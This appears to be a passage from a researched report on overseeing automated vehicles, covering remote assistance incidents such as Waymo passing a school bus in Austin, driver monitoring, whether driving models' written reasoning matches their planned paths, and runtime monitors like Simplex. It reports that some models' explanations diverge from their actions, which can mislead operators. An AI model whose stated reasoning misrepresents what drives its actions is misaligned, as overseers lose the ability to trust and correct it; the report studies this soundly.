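5. If it uses the answer, the ADS still works out the steering and speed itself.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, write that the remote assistant's input replaces the perception input, while the rest of the automated driving system runs as before. They also argue that an assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped, and that stopping can disrupt traffic. A remote driver could take over while the vehicle is moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, so he has a commercial reason to stress this limit of remote assistance.

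A remote assistant sees the road through the vehicle's own cameras, so glare that hides a flashing lamp from a camera also hides it from the assistant. The assistant can give a second judgement of the scene but has no independent sensor to check it against.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

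The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an unoccupied Waymo car that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

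The car had already responded safely, but the remote assistant's answer undid that. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No", what the images showed, or how long the answer took. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, suggests that the reason may have been a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence. Neither fits the published facts well. The stop arms were out throughout the exchange, so an image would have had to be many seconds old to mislead the assistant, and Waymo's typical delay is a fraction of a second. The assistants who need only a foreign licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The assistant may have misread a poor image or answered too quickly. Five human drivers with a direct view of the bus also failed to stop.

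A software defect also caused such violations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo had updated all the affected cars before the Austin incident. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Neither agency has published how many of the incidents involved an assistant's answer.

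It is unclear whether Waymo's cars do worse than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin by January 2026. Waymo responded that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, and that human drivers commit more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. But the city has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals are not directly comparable. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A proper comparison would need to account for how many school buses each group encountered.

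Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, also points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. Those cameras provide an independent check on the car, which the remote assistant did not. Elsewhere, a report depends on someone happening to see the car.

The NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News, so a finding on the probable cause is unlikely before early 2027.

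### Advice that the car can reject

The companies argue that their assistants give advice and do not supervise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. If no assistant responds, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, the ADS has to validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it.

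With this arrangement, a vehicle that can keep itself safe does not depend on a remote person's reaction time or a mobile signal, and no one has to watch dozens of vehicles at once. If a person gives a bad answer about which of two lanes to take around roadworks, an ADS that can detect obstacles has a good basis for rejecting it.

In the Austin case, by contrast, the ADS had sent the question because its own evidence was inconclusive. To reject the "No", it would have needed evidence that it weighted more heavily than the assistant's judgement. As an invented example, suppose the ADS put the chance of active signals at 70% and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the chance of active signals to about 11%. An ADS set to move off whenever the chance is below 20% would then do so, while one set to wait until it is below 1% would stay where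 it is.

The ability to reject advice therefore protects people only if the designers set a strict enough threshold for dangerous cases. They could also require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. With the same figures, a single assistant would let the car pass one in 20 buses with active signals, and two would do so for one in 400. This assumes their errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if both see the same unclear image.

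In the Austin incident, the ADS followed dangerous advice, which justifies the doubt that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cast on the companies' assurances about such advice. One case cannot show how often an ADS rejects dangerous advice, because when it does, the car stays at the kerb and the event doesn't make the news.

### What the companies told the senator

Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and published his findings on 31 March. All seven withheld the intervention rates he asked for. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves and that, without a common standard, companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading."

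May Mobility's point is valid, since a company can lower its request rate by making its cars less cautious. But that is a reason to publish more figures. Reporting how often vehicles request help, how often assistants answer wrongly, and how often an answer prevents a mistake would be far more informative than reporting the number of requests alone.

In another example with invented figures, the ADS alone would get 2,000 of 100,000 questions wrong. Assistants correct 95% of these errors but also give a wrong answer to 0.5% of the questions the ADS would have got right. That leaves 100 of the original errors and adds 490 new ones, so assistance cuts errors from 2,000 to 590. If the ADS alone would get only 200 wrong, the same assistants would leave 10 of those errors and add 499, raising the total from 200 to 509. The Austin incident is equally compatible with both cases. Assistants who clearly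 helped when a fleet was new could add more errors than they correct as the ADS improves, and only the company would be able to notice.

At least some of the raw material exists. Aurora records every session from the moment an assistant opens the tool, and reviews the recordings.

The companies disclosed more about network delay, as the figures collected by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey show. A dash means the senator's report gives no figure.

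| Company | Typical one-way delay, milliseconds | Worst case, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | — |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | — |
| Nuro | 200 | — |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given |

The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters most for Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figure for its delay. No research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

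When a stationary car sends a query, a tenth of a second more or less hardly matters compared with the time until a person picks up the request. The senator also asked for this figure, and Aurora answered that its trucks stay safe without a reply. The wait depends mainly on staffing. According to Axios, Waymo has roughly 70 assistants on duty, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

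### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's ratio of one assistant to about 43 cars works as long as the cars request help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

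City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 robotaxi stoppages of two minutes or more during San Francisco's December power outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Two minutes is 480 times Waymo's overseas network delay of 250 milliseconds. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher waited 53 minutes (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews moved two more (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

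A rough calculation shows how quickly a queue can form. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, and each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour on an ordinary day, the requests keep 25 assistants busy, and 70 are more than enough. If 500 cars in a blackout each send a request every two minutes, those cars alone need 125 assistants. Waymo's real numbers are not public, but any staffing plan based on average demand has this weakness, because one outside event can make hundreds of cars request help at once.

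Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not entirely clear, because Waymo had written the confirmation rule into the software as a precaution during its early deployment. The rule was reasonable for a small fleet, but Waymo kept it as the fleet grew, and it became a hazard.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a hearing in March its representatives could not say how many people it had added. According to KQED, its cars were involved in another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

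Cars that make more decisions on their own will send fewer requests, which shortens the queue but removes a human check from some crossings. The effect on safety at these junctions depends on how many mistakes the assistants had been catching. If they approved nearly every crossing, the check mostly added delay.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

A car that cannot continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a robotaxi waiting in a live traffic lane has reached one. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard of safety, and argues that whether a system counts as Level 4 depends on what it does while it waits for help.

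Even a well-chosen stopping place is only the least risky option available at the time. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might stop in this way, including a failed sensor, a lost radio link, flash ice, roadworks and interference by a passenger. Somebody then has to decide whether the car should stay there, rejoin the traffic, or drive with reduced performance to a better place.

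Whether the operator should let the car continue depends on why it stopped, and a passed self-test is enough to decide only in some cases. After a software crash, a restart and a clean self-test may be good evidence that the car can go on. If the car stopped because of flash ice, every component may pass while the road is as slippery as before. If a camera has failed, the operator may have lost the view needed to check whether the next lane is clear. Kröger and Brettin note that the operator usually relies on data from the vehicle itself and has to turn to other sources when the vehicle cannot supply them.

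An operator who has had little to do must suddenly understand an unfamiliar scene, talk to the passengers if necessary, check that the cause of the problem has gone, approve a way back into traffic, and watch how the car behaves afterwards. Other cars may need help at the same time. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors, though fewer as they gain experience. Their paper analyses scenarios for privately owned cars and does not test operators, so it identifies where mistakes could happen but not how often.

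A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why moving a stopped car can be worse than leaving it. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but the software had not recognised that a person was under the car.

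When a Waymo car hit a child at low speed in Santa Monica in January 2026, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that an assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had walked to the kerb by herself. In that situation, a person who can look around the car before it moves may notice something the controller misses, and a minute's delay does no harm. The Star reports that Waymo lets only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, move a stopped vehicle.

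### Drivers who supervise their own cars

The driver of a Level 2 car has to supervise it continuously, and several research groups have put cameras in cars to see how people do this. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 cases in which Tesla owners switched off Autopilot, the company's system for steering and speed control. With Autopilot on, the drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than they did just after switching it off. They did not compensate with longer looks ahead. This change in attention does not necessarily mean more danger, because a driver may reasonably relax on an easy stretch and switch the system off as the road gets harder.

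Driver-assistance systems monitor drivers to try to keep them attentive. Older systems measure force on the steering wheel, which is a poor proxy for attention. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, 14 people used Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Over the weeks, the drivers learned how to stop the warnings and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each one.

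A camera aimed at the face is better because it can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyes are closed, so it can catch a driver who is asleep or looking down at a phone. How well it works depends on the rule the manufacturer applies to those measurements. Under the weak rule in the San Antonio Ford, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. Such a driver would watch the road about 4% of the time and, at that car's speed, travel about 160 metres between glances. In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and judged 11 of them poor and only one acceptable.

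A stricter timer would still miss a driver who looks at the road without taking it in, as some did in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes also doesn't measure alcohol. A week after the San Antonio crash, another Ford in the same hands-free mode hit stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed two people, and prosecutors charged its driver with homicide while driving under the influence.

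In April 2024 NHTSA published the largest official review of crashes with partial automation, covering 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was, or may have been, in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, more than enough time for an attentive driver to brake, and in 19 of these for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver attention were too weak for how freely drivers could use the system.

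Crash reviews leave out cases where the driver braked in time. These are hard to count even with complete logs, because the driver may have braked to prevent a collision or only to keep a bigger gap. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) shows one way to tell the difference. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in Arizona in 2019 with trained safety drivers. Whenever a safety driver took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. In 29 cases, or about one every 210,000 miles, the simulated car touched another road user or object. The figure depends on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other people would have reacted, and it describes paid staff and software that is now seven years old. No manufacturer has published an equivalent count for ordinary owners.

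## Whether a learned controller's explanations match its behaviour

Drivers and remote assistants often judge an automated car by the picture of the road on a screen, and some newer controllers also generate explanations in words. The picture and the explanations may or may not reflect what determines the steering, depending on how the developer built the controller.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

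In a modular controller, perception software turns camera and radar signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses a path around them. An end-to-end controller uses networks trained together to turn sensor signals directly into motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, says that the end-to-end design removes the hand-built interfaces between perception, prediction and planning.

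A modular car's screen can draw the same list of objects that the planner uses, so anyone watching can see which objects the planner is using. A pedestrian missing from the list is missing from both the screen and the plan. An end-to-end car may have no such list, but its developer can add a separate output to draw objects. This output shares the network's early layers with the steering but has its own final layers, so it can show a pedestrian who has no effect on the steering, or miss one for whom the car brakes.

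Many designs fall between these two. For example, a planner may use internal features from the perception network while the screen shows boxes computed from the same features. The boxes are then good evidence of what the planner could have used, but not of what it did use.

A driver cannot tell from the screen whether a car uses the vehicles and lanes it displays to steer, and developers' descriptions don't always make this clear. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software described the city-driving part as a single end-to-end network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. The car's screen still showed vehicles and lanes, but Tesla did not explain in the notes whether the steering depended on those detections.

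### Models that write before they steer

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is a prominent example. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how the first model works:

1. The model converts camera images and the car's recent motion into a sequence of numerical codes.
2. A language model reads the codes and writes a short reasoning trace, such as a decision to move right because barricades block the left side of the lane.
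3. A second network, the action expert, reads the language model's stored internal values for the images, the motion and the trace.
4. It starts from random noise and refines it in about ten steps into a path of 64 points, covering roughly the next six seconds.

The whole process took 99 milliseconds in NVIDIA's road tests. The company later renamed the model Alpamayo 1, according to the model card *Alpamayo 1*, and followed it with Alpamayo 1.5 and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super. *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* reports that NVIDIA intended the models to train smaller ones, not to run directly in vehicles, and that the traces are meant to help developers understand the models' choices.

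The action expert also receives the images and the car's motion, so it can produce a sensible path without using the reasoning trace. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets out a stricter design, in which the scene can affect the path only through the reasoning. But a planner needs the images to drive well, because a sentence about barricades doesn't give the exact shape of the lane.

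In some other designs, the path does not depend on the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce both the path and the text from shared visual features, and warns that the text may be a rationalisation added afterwards.

### How to test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. It can be plausible, and even correct about the road, without being faithful. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness in two ways. They first kept the images fixed, changed the model's text and measured how far its path moved. They then removed an object from the images and let the model produce new text and a new path.

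Suppose a car plans to move left around a truck stopped on the right, and its trace gives the truck as the reason. To check whether the path depends on the trace, a tester rewrites the trace to put the truck on the left and tells the car to move right. Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so the tester also tries a paraphrase with the same meaning. Blanking the cameras shows how far the path moves when the model can't see.

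| Change | Average distance from the original path |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the trace | 0.1 m |
| Reverse the trace | 0.3 m |
| Blank the cameras | 2.0 m |

Reversing the trace's meaning accounts for 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 m, or 10% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The car still passed the truck on the left, so the trace had little effect on which side it took.

In the second test, the tester erases the truck from the images. If the new trace still mentions a truck, it does not reflect the scene. If the trace no longer mentions the truck but the car still swerves, the truck was probably not the reason for the swerve. If both the trace and the path change, the explanation passes the test but could still be wrong, because erasing the truck could have changed each of them separately.

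Manalu and colleagues found a case where the explanations of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, didn't match its behaviour. Its reasoning trace gave a stopped truck on the left as the reason for moving right. After they erased the truck, the trace called for moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

### Does the path follow the text?

For *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues built a set of about 50,000 driving examples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs, and trained several models on different parts of it. On simulated driving over three seconds, scored out of 100, a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4, one trained without reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. Replacing the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another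 scene lowered its score only to 92.2.

These models needed the car's speed, recent positions and route, which they received as text. Without this information, the score fell to 79.2. When Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, one model reversed its planned manoeuvre. Its written reasoning still gave the correct direction for the scene in every sample the researchers checked.

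These results also show a weakness in the test. A model with no visual input can't respond to a pedestrian, so its high score means that the test seldom required such a response. In most driving, the car continues what it was already doing, so reasoning can add little. A model might depend more on its reasoning in unusual situations, but an average over ordinary ones wouldn't show this.

Manalu and colleagues measured changes in the path itself, using four existing models and two datasets of real driving. The percentages below are calculated from their averages. As in the truck example, the effect of a paraphrase is subtracted first, and the rest is compared with the effect of blanking the cameras.

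| Model and dataset | Delete the text | Insert a decision from another scene | Rewrite the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 1% | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 4% | 10% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 1% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 2% | 15% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 14% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to the presence of text than to its content. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the decision in the text moved the path 14% to 19% as much as changing the camera input did, while deleting the text had almost no effect. One explanation is that the text usually repeats what the action expert already gets from the images, so it affects the path only when the two conflict.

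Other evidence supports the view that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning traces have some influence on its path. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) used software to find and correct faulty traces, which raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0% and made the paths more accurate. But in *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 traces that called for incompatible behaviour, and the path did not change. They tested only one scene, so this is weak evidence against an average effect.

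Making the path always follow the text would not necessarily be safer. If about 24% of Alpamayo 1.5's traces are wrong, as *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports, an action expert that always followed them would act on a wrong reason in about a quarter of scenes. If the trace reads "the road is clear" but the car brakes for a pedestrian, the explanation is unfaithful but the action is right. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) presents a method that varies the trace's weight while the action expert computes the path. In simulation, this method drove better than any fixed weight. It may be good engineering, but it makes it even harder for an observer to tell whether the displayed reason affected the path.

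### Does the text match the scene and the manoeuvre?

The text responds to changes in the images more reliably than the path responds to changes in the text. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had given as a reason, the new text consistently stopped mentioning it. The rest of the text can still be inaccurate. *When Reasoning Helps Action* gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 kept its distance from a van that was blocking the way according to its text, but was actually in the next lane.

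An operator may care less about causes than about whether the car will do what the text describes. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, using a new collection of 1,000 unusual scenarios, including roadworks, accidents and bad weather. They compared the steering and acceleration described in each reasoning trace with the planned path. In one example, the text described slowing down and steering slightly left around a lane closure, but the path went straight on at the same speed.

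At least one stated action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of all the models, but its path matched its text completely in only 14% of scenarios. A complete match requires all four actions to agree, so this figure makes the mismatch look larger than it is. On average, the path matched 56% of the stated actions. If each of the four actions had an independent 56% chance of matching, all four would match about 10% of the time.

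When the text and the planned path disagreed, the text was usually right. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of vehicle motion to convert the stated actions into a path, which was typically better than the one the driving model had planned. This makes the disagreement more worrying for an operator, who would read a sensible response to the lane closure and have no reason to intervene.

Manalu and colleagues also compared stated directions with planned ones. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 PhysicalAI-AV scenes, which is no better than chance. The measure may explain part of this low score, because it uses only the side on which the path ends. At 50 km/h a car covers about 89 metres in 6.4 seconds, and a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre would shift it about 4 metres to one side over that distance.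 If the bend went right, a correctly stated nudge of one metre to the left would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart on DriveLM, so its statements may mostly have concerned turns, which are easier to score.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by testing whether an automated car stops for an obstacle in its path. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into thousands of real scenes, at a point the automated car would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. Apart from the object's shadow, they changed nothing else in the images. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects in the front camera's view.

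The six driving models tested reacted weakly to the pedestrian. The Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian in their text but mostly failed to act. Even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of the planned paths led to a collision. Excluding cases where hard braking could not have prevented a collision hardly changed the results. When a model's text mentions a pedestrian, an operator can therefore be fairly confident that the model has detected the pedestrian, but not that the car will stop.

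### Training the two to agree

Developers can reward a model during training when its planned path matches its written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* used rules to classify the path into actions such as braking or steering left, and compared these with the actions stated in the reasoning. In one example from before this training, the model correctly wrote that it should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never moved off.

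When the researchers rewarded only the quality of the model's reasoning, the reasoning improved, but its agreement with the model's behaviour fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85 and the paths became more accurate. Training a model only to write better explanations can therefore make it more misleading. These results come from a small version of the model. If the agreement score uses the same rules as the reward, it may overstate the improvement in situations the rules describe badly.

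The later tests suggest that such training helps but does not solve the problem. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference between the versions of Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 they tested is that Alpamayo 1.5 had this kind of reward-based training. It responded more consistently to changes in its text, but its path completely matched its text only 16% of the time in Wagner and colleagues' unusual scenarios. Song and colleagues also tried reward-based training, but they rewarded accurate paths and correct output format rather than agreement between text and path, and their models kept relying on speed and position.

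A model rewarded for agreement between its explanation and its planned path can earn the reward by changing either one to fit the other. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* separates these possibilities by calling an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches the action and mechanistically faithful if it helps cause the action. Training directly for mechanistic faithfulness is generally impractical because checking it requires repeated interventions on the text. A behaviourally faithful explanation would still help an operator anticipate what the car will do next, as long as nobody mistakes it for the reason for the action.

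*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes training models on examples from a planner that follows written rules. The planner produces both a path and a record of the constraints and safety checks that led to it, and the researchers turn this record into the reasoning text. The text therefore describes how the rule-based planner actually chose the path. A model trained on these examples could still learn to imitate the text and the path separately, so it needs the same tests as any other learned model.

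### Confidence scores

A controller can also attach a number to what it reports, such as a 90% probability that an object is a cyclist. The scores are calibrated if, among all the objects that receive 90%, about 90% really are cyclists. To measure calibration, engineers usually sort predictions into groups with similar scores, and then compare each group's average score with the share of predictions that were correct:

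expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − average score in group b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern image-recognition networks tended to be overconfident. The calibration error of one 110-layer network was about 16.5%. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single constant, chosen using images kept out of training, cut this to about 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

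That correction works for images like those used to choose the constant. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on blurred or otherwise degraded images, and every method's calibration got worse as the degradation increased. Averaging several separately trained networks held up best. A network corrected on ordinary images could still be overconfident on degraded ones, which is a serious weakness in a car because the driver most needs a reliable confidence score in fog or glare.

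An average can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector gives a score of 90% to 10,000 objects, 9,500 in clear weather and 500 in fog. If it is correct for 91% of the objects in clear weather and 60% of those in fog, it is correct for about 89.5% overall, and its calibration error is about half a percentage point. In fog, however, the score is 30 points too high. Developers would need to measure calibration separately for each condition, and they can do this only for conditions they have thought of and recorded. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs, covered in the next section, are meant to handle the other conditions.

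Even a perfectly calibrated score does not show whether the detector has missed a pedestrian, or whether the planned path avoids detected pedestrians.

### Finding faults and supervising a drive

The strongest argument for imperfect explanations is that they help engineers decide where to look for a fault. When a model's text mentions the inserted pedestrian but its path doesn't avoid her, the fault probably lies in how the model turns recognition into action. Theodoridis and colleagues tried to fix this kind of fault in another model, ReCogDrive, by retraining only the part that produces the path. The model learned to brake hard, even for kinds of objects that were not used in the retraining, and its ordinary driving barely got worse.

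The traces suggested a different fault with stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models learned to treat vehicles ahead as moving by default. An engineer can test this by adding more parked cars to the training data and running the same scenes again. If the suspicion is wrong, the engineer loses some computing time.

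A driver sees a scene only once and has to act before knowing whether the explanation was right. At 240 words a minute, reading a 16-word trace takes four seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres, and a model that planned every 99 milliseconds would replace its path about 40 times. European aviation guidance, covered below, also separates explanations for developers from explanations for people operating the system.

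A remote assistant helping a stopped car has time to read the controller's explanation and could compare it with the camera images. This could reveal that the model has mistaken a van in the next lane for an obstruction, but it could not reveal an object the cameras missed. The planned path is a better guide to what the car will do next, because the car will try to follow it even if the explanation describes something else.

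## Automatic monitors that check the controller

The main argument for having a second machine check the controller is that a runtime monitor can do so many times a second while the car is moving. A remote assistant can compare a stopped car's explanation with its camera images, but no person can do this as often for a moving car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react, but only 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. A monitor also keeps applying the same test through long uneventful periods, which Bainbridge argued people cannot do.

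A monitor needs something to compare the controller with. Aircraft flight controls use a second calculation, the Simplex arrangement uses a limit on what the vehicle may do, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the controller's training data.

### Paired computers in aircraft

On modern Airbus aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick or the autopilot. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, describe how each computer checks itself:

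1. A command channel works out how to move the surface.
2. A monitoring channel, with its own processor, memory, power supply and software, checks the command channel's work.
3. If their results differ significantly, the channel that detects the difference cuts the computer's connections to the outside, so that it sends no order instead of a wrong one.
4. Another computer, already running on standby, takes over almost instantly.

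On the A340-600, four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and one is enough.

Using one computer channel to check another works well against a short circuit or a broken component, which is unlikely to affect both channels in the same way. It works less well against a wrong assumption that both channels share. The Airbus on Qantas flight 72 had computers that were checked this way, and they still pitched the aircraft down in response to false data.

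Airbus therefore also uses two types of computer with different processors and software, the second type being simpler. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both computers of one type. Traverse and colleagues cite this as evidence that the second type is worth having. They also found that two design teams choosing their own components are now likely to pick some of the same parts, because there are so few suppliers, so the teams agree in advance to choose different ones.

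### A simple controller in reserve

A second calculation is a good check only if engineers can specify what the right answer is, which they usually cannot do for a learned controller. Simplex avoids this problem by checking where the vehicle is heading. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 and by Sha in 2001, who described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". It works like this:

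1. The complex controller drives or flies as usual.
2. A monitor tracks how close the vehicle is to a safety limit.
3. At a threshold somewhat short of the limit, a switch gives control to a simple, trusted controller.
4. Once the vehicle is safely back inside the threshold, the monitor may return control to the complex one.

The threshold has to allow for every delay. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 0.2 seconds to detect a problem and switch, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers about 3 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking, so the monitor has to act at least 17 metres before an obstacle.

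US Air Force F-16s carry a system of this type to avoid flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Here the system monitors the pilot instead of a complex controller.

The main aviation standard for such designs is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standards organisation ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It allows a manufacturer to use a function that it cannot verify by the usual methods, such as a learned controller, if verified components keep the aircraft within safe limits. These components are the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an input manager, which checks sensor data before the others use it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these components must meet the same level of assurance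 that the function would have needed.

Designers also have to work out where the arrangement provides protection:

protected conditions = conditions some monitor covers ∩ conditions some fallback covers

If a monitor works at any height but the fallback needs 300 feet to pull up, the aircraft may use the learned controller only above 300 feet. ASTM requires designers to limit the learned controller to conditions where both the monitor and the fallback work, and to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It only recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, which the designer chooses.

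*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration based on the first edition of this standard. A neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. The monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could command it to slow down or stop. The engineers deliberately used a badly trained network, for example one trained only on morning images that had to steer in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but the slides give no detection or false alarm rates.

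### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A learned controller is most likely to go wrong when its inputs differ from its training data, so a monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) tested such a monitor in a flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from camera images. During the tests, rain, snow or darkness could set in.

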